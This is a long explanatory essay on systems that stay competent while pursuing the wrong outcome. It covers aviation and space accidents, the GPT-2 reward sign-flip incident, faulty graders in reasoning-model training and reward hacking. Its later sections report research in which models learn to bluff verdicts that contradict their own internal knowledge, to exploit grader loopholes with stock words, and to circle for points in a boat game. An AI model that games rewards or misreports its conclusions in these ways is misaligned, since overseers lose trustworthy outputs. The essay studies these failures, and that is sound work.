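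The same plane had flown with the same bad sensor the day before. After MCAS activated 12 times, that crew switched off the motor that moved the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and reached Jakarta safely. Apart from MCAS and the instruments that depended on the sensor, the aircraft could fly normally.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four nose-down movements that the crew did not initiate. The left angle-of-attack sensor had recorded 74.5 degrees, The Seattle Times reports, although the risk of a stall typically begins at an angle below 20 degrees. Investigators disagree about why the reading was wrong. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. It rejects the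 Ethiopian report's finding of electrical problems as unsupported by evidence, according to Flightradar24.

Boeing then changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading and never moves the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column. MCAS now does nothing when the sensors disagree, so Boeing in effect chose a capability failure. The Ariane board recommended almost the opposite, that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimate. Both approaches make sense, because pilots can fly a 737 without MCAS, but a rocket can't steer without knowing which way it is pointing.

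### Feedback control with a wrong target or sensor

MCAS is a form of feedback control. A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. If the target or the sensor is wrong, the controller works just as steadily toward the wrong state.

A thermostat shows how. Suppose that a room settles at 15°C without heating and that its owner sets the thermostat to 20°C. When the true temperature is T, the sensor reads T + b, where b is the sensor's error. The room loses heat in proportion to T − 15, while the heater supplies heat in proportion to the shortfall the sensor shows, 20 − (T + b). The temperature settles where the two are equal:

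T − 15 = g · (20 − T − b)

T = (15 + g · (20 − b)) / (1 + g)

Here g is the strength of the heater's response, defined as the heat it adds per degree of apparent shortfall divided by the heat the room loses per degree above 15.

| Strength g | Room with a sound sensor | Room with a sensor that reads 4°C too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5°C | 19.5°C |
| 4 | 19.0°C | 22.2°C |
| 9 | 19.5°C | 23.1°C |
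| 99 | 19.95°C | 23.9°C |

When the sensor works correctly, a stronger response always brings the room closer to 20°C. With the faulty sensor, the weakest heater gets closest to 20°C, because its weak response happens to cancel most of the sensor's error. The strongest heater still controls the temperature well, but it keeps the room very close to 24°C instead of 20°C. Even in a cold spell that would bring the unheated room down to 5°C, it holds the room at 23.8°C.

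The formula depends on the target and the sensor's error only through the difference 20 − b, so in a controller this simple, a wrong goal has the same effect as a wrong temperature reading. A thermostat with a perfect sensor, set to 24°C by mistake, would heat the room exactly as the one with the faulty sensor does.

The two errors differ once the system has a second source of information. A second thermometer would expose the faulty sensor but not the mistaken setting, because both thermometers would show the room at 24°C, as instructed. This asymmetry is behind the slogan "reality hits back", and the accidents partly support it. On the Lion Air flight, the right-hand sensor contradicted the left one, and the cockpit instruments showed a fairly level plane at a relatively high speed. On the way to Mars, the tracking data contradicted the thruster file. In both cases the facts needed to correct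 the false belief were available, but such facts help only if someone connects them to the part of the system that acts.

The thermostat settles because its faulty sensor still responds to the heater. If the measurement no longer reflects what the controller does, the controller will keep acting until something else stops it. A thermostat whose sensor is stuck at 10°C will run the heater at the same power forever. Knight's router had this problem because, without the counter, Power Peg's input was the same after a million trades as after none. Ariane's main computer had it too, because its input was a diagnostic pattern that did not measure the rocket's angle. So did MCAS on the Ethiopian flight, if the vane had broken off. The Lion Air sensor still moved with the airflow, but the nose would have had to drop about 21 degrees too far before the reading looked normal.

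### Where "wrong goal" fits and where it stretches

To distinguish redirection from capability failure, one can ask which skills survived, whether the behaviour consistently produced one outcome, and whether more skill would have made the result worse.

| Accident | Which part failed | What kept working | One consistent outcome? | Worse with more skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Both inertial units | Main computer, nozzles, engines | No | With faster steering, yes |
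| Mars Climate Orbiter | Units in one ground program | The spacecraft and the navigation software | A path too close to Mars | No, better tracking would have helped |
| Knight Capital | The counter for filled orders | Order routing | Endless trading | Yes |
| 737 MAX | One sensor | MCAS and the tail motor | Nose down | With a stronger MCAS, yes |

Skills survived in every case, but the cases differ on the second question. A different diagnostic pattern could have produced a different turn, so Ariane's computer was not steering toward any particular wrong course. I would call this a capability failure of the rocket as a whole, even though one of its parts kept steering with full force.

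The Mars orbiter's target altitude was 226 km throughout, but it reached 57 km because the navigators were wrong about where it was. Better tracking would have saved the mission, while a better engine would have carried out the last correction more exactly and still missed. The outcome fits the definition of redirection, since a competent system reached a place its makers did not intend, but "wrong goal" is a misleading name for it because 57 km was never the target.

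MCAS is closer to a wrong goal. Boeing originally let it move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, out of a possible 4.2, after test flights showed that 0.6 was too little at low speed. KNKT notes that at the new limit, two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the maximum nose-down position. The added capability improved the plane's handling when the sensor worked, but made the plane much harder to save when the sensor was faulty.

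Even here, the rule "if the reading is high and the flaps are up, move the tail" predicts what MCAS did on both Lion Air flights at least as well as any goal would, which makes it a device by Langosco and colleagues' comparison. When the first of the two crews cut power to the tail motor, the nose-down commands stopped having any effect, and the software had no other way to lower the nose. Similarly, Power Peg would have stopped trading if anyone had unplugged the servers.

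In the argument about advanced AI, people worry about systems that work around such obstacles. The accidents show that a system can remain competent despite an error and do great harm without searching for new ways to reach its goal. They are not evidence about what a system that does search would do.

### What counts of software bugs leave out

Four accidents can't show which outcome is more common. These are famous because the losses were large, and the makers' tests had missed all four errors. Surveys of software bugs cover many more cases. Crashes mostly outnumbered wrong output in the survey by Yu and colleagues and in *The Foundation Cracks*.

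Surveys like these sort bugs by symptom, which fits the four accidents badly. The Mars orbiter software would count as "wrong output", the same category as a program that printed random digits. The Ariane overflow would count as a crash, although the crash was only the first stage of the accident. MCAS might not count at all, because it was doing what Boeing had designed it to do when it lowered the nose in response to a high reading. A search for redirection in a bug database would therefore probably miss MCAS, the clearest example of the four.

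A silent wrong result turns into redirection only if something competent acts on it and the actions add up to a particular outcome. During the orbiter's first four months in space, the thruster files had such obvious format errors that the navigators did not use them and worked instead from the contractor's emails about the timing of the firings. The wrong unit in the files therefore did no harm at first. Once engineers had repaired the format, the navigators began to rely on the files, and the unit error could affect the course.

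The way people report bugs also distorts the counts. A crash interrupts the user's work and usually leaves an error message to copy into a report, whereas a wrong answer is reported only if someone checks it. If a program had equal numbers of crashes and wrong answers, and users reported 90% of the crashes but only 20% of the wrong answers, crashes would make up 82% of the reports.

On the morning of Knight's losses, before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". They were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The Mars navigators discussed the conflicting data by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting anomalies, so a survey of formal reports would have found nothing.

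The most serious case is the Lion Air flight on the day before the crash. Afterwards the captain reported the three warnings that had appeared on the displays and panel, but not the stall warning that had shaken the control column throughout the flight. The captain also didn't report that the tail had moved without the pilots' command or that the crew had switched off its motor. Without a record of the most important behaviour, the mechanics worked on the reported warnings and released the plane for flight 610.

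Surveys are also biased in the other direction. They miss many crashes, because a programmer whose code crashes on the first run usually fixes it within minutes and never files a report. Nobody knows how large either omission is, so the reported shares are a poor guide to how often each kind of error occurs.

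## The flipped sign that made GPT-2 write the worst text it could

Unlike the systems in those four accidents, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 learned from data, and in 2019 a coding mistake redirected it almost completely toward a wrong goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident in a single paragraph near the end.

The team was training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. The model wrote four continuations of each passage, each about a sentence long, and paid labellers picked the most "positive and happy" one. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. GPT-2 then wrote about two million continuations, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring text more likely. In some runs, the labellers kept judging new samples during training,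 and the team retrained the reward model on their choices.

Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its attitude was positive.

While reorganising the code, someone accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. GPT-2 soon continued every passage, however innocent, with sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues call the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only when the run had finished. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, would have let a labeller halt the training.

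That suggestion implies that labellers were reading the output as it got worse. They had no way to stop it, and they probably made it worse by doing their job properly. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a video about the incident, explains that low ratings for explicit text trained the grader to recognise such text more reliably, and the flipped sign turned each low rating into a reward.

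A more accurate grader would therefore have produced a worse model, which is a sign of redirection. GPT-2 also kept its command of English, and it produced the same kind of text from any starting point. This case fits the definition of redirection better than the rocket, the Mars probe or even MCAS.

"Maximally bad" is an exaggeration. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the incident, one commenter objects that the output was nowhere near the worst possible. It was the worst only by the standard of the labellers' instructions. The researchers wanted happy text, and the opposite would have been gloomy text, but their most strongly worded prohibition was against something else, and producing that became the model's goal.

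### Why the text stayed fluent

The reward model's score was only part of what GPT-2 trained on. The full score for a text was

R = r − b · log(p / q)

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the model in training gives the text, and q is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives it. If the two probabilities are equal, log(p/q) is 0 and the second term vanishes. If training has made the text far more likely, the second term becomes a large deduction. Researchers call this term the KL penalty because the average of log(p/q) over the texts that the trained model writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number b sets how heavily that movement is penalized. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most training of this kind still uses such a penalty as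 of 2026.

The penalty was also part of the task, because the labellers judged only the style of a continuation and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

In a test run, they removed the penalty and replaced the labellers with a program that rated how likely a product review was to be positive. For passage after passage, the model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the program rated 99.97% likely to be positive. The sentence is worthless, even though the sign of the reward was correct. Text often degrades like this when a model optimises an imperfect score too hard.

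### Two signs, four outcomes

Ziegler and colleagues say that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This looks backwards at first, because reversing only r would already have produced fluent bad text, and reversing the penalty too would have ruined it.

The explanation makes sense if "reward" means the full score R. Flipping R reverses both its terms, so the model is rewarded for drifting away from normal English. A second flip, applied only to the penalty, corrects its sign and leaves r reversed. This is a reconstruction, since OpenAI never published the faulty code, but the video script gives the same one.

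An invented example shows the effect. Let b be 0.1, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used in one of their other tasks, and compare three texts:

- a good text, with r = 2 and log(p/q) = 1
- a fluent bad text, with r = −2 and log(p/q) = 1
- gibberish, with r = −1 and log(p/q) = 60

With the intended score, the good text gets 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 and the gibberish gets −1 − 0.1 × 60 = −7. The other combinations of signs work the same way:

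| Reward r | KL penalty | Good text | Fluent bad text | Gibberish | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.9 | −2.1 | −7 | Good text |
| Flipped | Flipped | −1.9 | 2.1 | 7 | Gibberish |
| Flipped | Correct | −2.1 | 1.9 | −5 | Fluent bad text |
| Correct | Flipped | 2.1 | −1.9 | 5 | Gibberish |

The second row shows what flipping the whole score once would have done, and the third shows what apparently happened. They differ by one minus sign, which was enough to turn a capability failure into redirection. In this example, the penalty's sign determines whether the model still writes English, and the sign of r determines what it writes about.

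The example treats log(p/q) as fixed, whereas in training it changes along with the model. The exact solution leads to the same conclusion. When the penalty has the correct sign, the best possible policy gives each text a probability proportional to

q · exp(r / b)

so it starts from the original model's probabilities and reweights them by the reward. If r is reversed, exp(r/b) becomes exp(−r/b), but q stays in the formula. Gibberish that was e⁶⁰ times less likely than an ordinary sentence under the original model would need a reward 6 points higher to catch up. The reward model's scores for ordinary GPT-2 text had a standard deviation of 1, so 6 points is a lot.

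If the penalty has the wrong sign, the best policy puts all its probability on a single text, the one that best combines a high reward with a near-zero probability under the original model. Training might never find that exact text, but it would push the model in that direction.

This mistake is easy to make. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces the sentiment training from OpenAI's released code and explains that the program computes the penalty word by word, then adds the reward model's score at the last word. Either term can therefore have the wrong sign while the other is correct. The post's description of the sum omits the penalty's minus sign, so taken literally, it would reward the model for drifting.

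Early in training, such an error barely shows. In Hugging Face's example, after one update the log ratios of a three-token continuation are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, which add up to about 0.26. With b at 0.15 and a reward of 0.4, the full score is 0.36 with the correct sign and 0.44 with the wrong one. But a model rewarded for drifting will drift further, which makes the term larger, and it can eventually dominate the score.

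### Sign errors with nothing to anchor the model

Ziegler and colleagues expected a sign error to produce gibberish, and other evidence suggests that this was a reasonable expectation. Some researchers deliberately reverse a sign to make a language model forget particular material. Ordinary training lowers a loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. Forgetting by "gradient ascent" raises that loss instead. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes the method as prone to catastrophic collapse. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) found that the model's performance on text it was supposed to remember collapsed within tens of training steps. The model's score for general usefulness dropped to zero, and its output turned to noise.

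The loss has a minimum of zero, when p is 1, but no upper limit as p approaches zero, so reversed training never finishes. It also gives the model no specific target, because almost any word is a wrong next word. The opposite of "happy text" was much more specific, because the labellers had taught the grader which text to score low.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* compares this with a version that adds a second term to keep other text intact. The push to forget is just as strong, but the added term makes training converge. The KL penalty played much the same role for GPT-2.

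A commenter in the forum discussion draws a similar distinction for future AI. A system that starts with no knowledge and trains on the negative of its intended objective will most likely fail to learn anything, which the commenter says happened "the many times I've done this myself". If a system already knows a great deal when its makers insert a goal with the wrong sign, the error could redirect it, but the commenter seriously doubts that advanced AI will be built this way. GPT-2 falls between the two cases. It had learned English before the faulty training began, and the penalty kept it close to a frozen copy of the original model, but it still had to learn the wrong goal through trial and error, which took enough time that people could have stopped it if they had been awake.

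Other things besides a KL penalty can protect competence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when b is zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model at all, which can lead to severe forgetting. Yet when *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems with checkable answers, removing the penalty hardly changed average accuracy on five tests, which was 53.4% with it and 54.0% without it. This may be partly because reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original model anyway, as Lambert reports from other research. The reward presumably helped too, because gibberish rarely gives the right answer. That protection would vanish if someone flipped the sign, because wrong answers, including gibberish, would then be rewarded.

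So a sign error seems to break a model by default, and to redirect it only when something the error didn't reverse preserves its skills. The evidence that breaking is the default comes mostly from the experience of people who train models, because nobody has published a count of sign errors. The GPT-2 incident is also famous because the outcome surprised the people who caused it.

### The summarizer that learned to copy

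The same project produced a second redirected model, this time with every sign correct. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 judgements from labellers for each. They told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The model learned to lift whole sentences from the source:

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
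| Sentences copied whole | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, after training | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Labellers preferred it to a human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers preferred it to the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The researchers disagreed with the labellers, writing in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They suspect that labellers wanted to work fast and so selected summaries that copied from the original text. Copying was a proxy for accuracy that labellers could check quickly. The last row of the table fits this suspicion, because labellers liked a program that copied the first three sentences even more than they liked the trained model.

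The KL penalty gave little protection here because it keeps a model close to the way it used to write, whether or not that serves the task. The original GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and newspaper sentences are fluent and on topic, so the model could copy more without changing much.

The model copied selectively. It reproduced the first three words of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time if the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". Ziegler and colleagues are cautious about crediting the training for this, since the original model also skipped greetings.

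This redirection is much milder than the first, and part of the intended goal survived, since the researchers wanted accurate summaries and mostly got them. When they started from a model already trained on human-written summaries, it copied only 6% of its sentences when summarizing Reddit posts and 30% when summarizing news articles, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. It paraphrased badly, often swapping names. The copying model had therefore arguably found the easiest way to do part of what the researchers asked, rather than pursued a wrong goal.

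The result may also depend on details of the training. Hugging Face ran the summarization code too and struggled to reproduce the copying. The reward went up, but the model overfitted and its summaries were poor.

OpenAI supervised its labellers more closely in its next attempt. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the researchers gave labellers frequent feedback and closely monitored how often labellers agreed with them. The accompanying paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports that researchers agreed with labellers nearly as often as with each other. The team also checked that the new models were not merely optimising length or the amount of copying. They had used larger models and more human feedback too, so better supervision may not explain the whole improvement.

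## Faulty graders in the training of reasoning models

Human graders such as OpenAI's labellers cost money and take shortcuts, so developers who train language models to reason prefer problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

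Most of the experiments described here use a training algorithm called GRPO or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three of eight answers pass, the average is 0.375, so each passing answer is 0.625 above it and each failing one 0.375 below it. The algorithm makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

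A faulty grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these mistakes. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. Four set-ups of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong answers, because a buggy program can pass every test if none of them triggers the bug. Language models used as graders also tend to accept too much, and some approve a response consisting only of a colon.

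### Useless rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn from a grader that ignores its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba, separately with different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before training, it solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
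|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the team selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded only answers that matched it.

Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse with the random, format and wrong-answer rewards. The OLMo models gained significantly only when the reward was correct.

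Shao and colleagues attribute much of the Qwen2.5-Math gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with the useless rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. The team got part of the same gain without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening cut the accuracy of one Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

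### Why the scores went up

Random rewards favour no answer over another on average, so the model's habit of writing code doesn't explain why they would make it write more. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, a limit in GRPO on how much one update can change a word's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This leaves more room for words the model already prefers, so random rewards may strengthen its existing habits overall. When the team switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although training became so erratic that single runs improved or worsened by chance.

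Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They calculate an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. They argue that it makes a model more confident in what it already does, but not necessarily more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which conflicts with the earlier Llama results. Gupta and Joshi note that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

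Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. The main evidence comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), as reported by Gupta and Joshi. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the model. As training with wrong-answer rewards continued, the model gave higher probabilities to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems, but lower probabilities to the problems and answers together. One would expect this if training strengthened a direct route from a problem to a stored answer and damaged the model's general language ability. Llama and OLMo got worse on both measures. The team traced the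 retrieval to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the model's score on leaked problems by turning particular neurons up or down.

Memorisation best explains the size of the Qwen2.5-Math gains. It also fits Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. On those problems, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But memorisation doesn't explain the Llama gains that Chen and colleagues found, or a small improvement that Yan and colleagues saw on a test without leaked answers. On that test, the model improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think this improvement may come from better-formatted solutions.

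The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* warns that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability. If the model mainly learned to recall answers instead of working them out, the useless rewards redirected it slightly, and the leaked test made this look like progress. The problem may affect other results too, because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a model from the Qwen family.

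### How bad a random grader can be

Most graders are more accurate than a coin toss. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how accurate a grader has to be if its mistakes are random. The deciding quantity is

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that the grader accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the average for the whole group is 0.55. Training still favours right answers, but the gap between the two average rewards, which equals J, is 0.5 instead of the 1 that a perfect grader would give, so the model learns more slowly.

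Now suppose the grader accepts 40% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which makes J −0.2. Right answers earn 0.4 on average and wrong ones earn 0.6, while the group's average is 0.5, so training makes wrong answers more likely.

Rad and colleagues express this as an equation for p, the probability that the model gives a wrong answer:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls toward 0 however noisy the grader is. If J is zero, p stays the same, and if J is negative, p rises toward 1. Random mistakes that leave J positive therefore change how fast the model learns but not the eventual result.

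The paper estimates that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. That is right when half of the answers are wrong, but the paper's equation implies a longer delay as the model improves. With the grader that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, learning is about three times slower than with a perfect grader once only 10% of answers are wrong, and about eight times slower once 1% are. By then a perfect grader's rewards are nearly uniform, so σ is small and dividing by it magnifies the remaining signal. The faulty grader magnifies the signal less because it keeps rejecting some right answers, which keeps σ large.

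To test the theory, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and altered the grader's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
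| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Lowering J slightly below zero destroyed almost all of the model's ability. This looks like capability failure, since rewarding wrong programs sets no specific target, just as the reversed training that makes models forget sets none. The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether a noisy grader would eventually produce the same accuracy as a perfect one.

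Other experiments only partly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a team reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the team reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4. The wrong-answer reward in *Spurious Rewards* is a bigger exception. It never went to a right answer, so J was negative, yet test scores rose.

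### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Rad and colleagues assume that a wrong answer's content doesn't affect its chance of passing. But many real graders make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes J during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a grader for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with an accurate grader brought accuracy to 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

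| The grader's error | What the model learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers in a common format | To avoid the format | A delay, then similar accuracy |
| Rejected right answers in English | To answer in Chinese (a Qwen model) | A longer delay |
| Accepted answers that were close enough | To give approximate answers | Accuracy stalled |
| Accepted anything with the word "Certainly" | To open with the word, then mostly reason correctly | Accuracy stalled at 64.3% |
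| Accepted anything with the word "python" | To write code and invent its output | Accuracy fell to 0.6% |

Rejecting right answers only slowed learning in these runs, because the model could still earn a reward by writing a right answer in another form. If a grader rejected every answer in some field, the model would have no rewards to learn from in that field.

Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. Once nearly every answer passes, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops, which explains the two cases where accuracy stalled. Rewarding the word "python" did more damage because it came with invented program output. Answers with such output were usually wrong, so rewarding them trained the model to abandon a method that worked. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to appear in worse answers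 and to a plateau if they came from better ones.

Shao and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar experiment. They rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any answer that contained "python", right or wrong, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose at least as much as it had with the Python opening. The model's answers were already more likely to be right when it wrote code. Much the same grading error can therefore destroy one model's ability and raise another's score.

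The grader's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict the damage well. Egashira and colleagues found that a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but produced a less accurate model. They suggest that the one-sided grader trained the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically. If so, the faulty grader would have redirected the model slightly, toward a consistently wrong number.

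Accidental grader errors can be harmless or ruinous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with existing test suites that passed some buggy programs. Gupta and Joshi report that this inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and that wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. In another case they describe, the grader was a language model that approved stock phrases, and by the end of training 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

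A rising reward can hide a drop in right answers. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are both accepted and right. If the grader later accepts 70% but half of those are wrong, the reward goes up while the share that is both accepted and right falls to 35%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this can reinforce itself, because the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the more training pushes the model toward wrong answers that pass.

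They also prove that nobody can detect such errors from the training record alone, even if it contains every answer, reward and update, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. Detecting them requires checking a sample of accepted answers by other means. In Moya and colleagues' experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such checks reversed the trend.

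The amount of checking needed depends on the error. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate grader on one step in ten, the stalled models mostly caught up, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

### Rewards that teach bluffing

A grader can also teach a model to give answers that contradict its own conclusions. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a short program is correct or buggy. A test can confirm a bug if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, but no number of tests can prove a program correct. The grader therefore gave a reward *b* for every verdict of "correct", without checking it, and a different reward *r* for "buggy" if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. A model that called a buggy program correct always received *b*, even if it had found the bug.

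Let *s* be the probability that the model's input works. An honest attempt earns s · r on average and a bluff earns *b*, so honesty should survive if

s · r / b > 1

One code model started with an *s* of 0.735. If both verdicts earn the same reward, the ratio is 0.735 and training favours bluffing. If a confirmed bug earns 1.5 times as much, the ratio is 1.10 and training should favour honesty. Tests of this rule covered two code models, logic puzzles, and maths problems where the model could earn a guaranteed reward by saying "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time.

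When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. In one comparison, a lottery replaced the real check and rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate. Honest verdicts initially earned the same average reward under both, but under the lottery that reward did not rise as the model improved. On logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real check recovered, giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. All four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing.

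Rewarding honesty much more caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models classified only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct, because they had learned to call programs buggy too often.

Bluffing is a clearer case of redirection than the "python" collapse. After one of the logic-puzzle models had learned to bluff, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the true answer from its internal activity, using a simple formula fitted before the training. The model had kept the relevant knowledge but consistently gave the verdict that got more reward. A more skilled model would have been less likely to learn to bluff, because a model that finds bugs more reliably gets more reward by being honest.

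The researchers used this to design a remedy. They first trained a model with a high reward for honest verdicts, which raised its success rate, and then cut the reward to a ratio of 0.92, based on the model's original success rate. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs, but when they trained the same model with the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%.

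## Systems that exploit a flawed reward

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, as the bluffing models did. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent to raise its score, assuming the score would reflect how well it raced.

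OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'. The agent steered and timed its turns well, and better driving would not have brought it closer to the finish.

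Google DeepMind (2020), in *Specification Gaming*, traces the problem to reward shaping, the practice of paying an agent for steps on the way to a goal. An agent that starts by acting at random may never finish a race, so a reward for finishing alone would teach it nothing. Payments along the way help it to learn, but they can also change which strategy earns the most. They are safe if they take a particular form, known as potential-based. Let Φ(s) measure progress in state s, for instance the distance covered along the course, and pay the agent Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Leaving aside the discount that many algorithms apply to later rewards, the payments on any route add up to

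Φ(end) − Φ(start)

so a boat that returns to its starting point has earned nothing. The targets in the lagoon paid again on every lap.

### Nine flawed rewards and agents of different sizes

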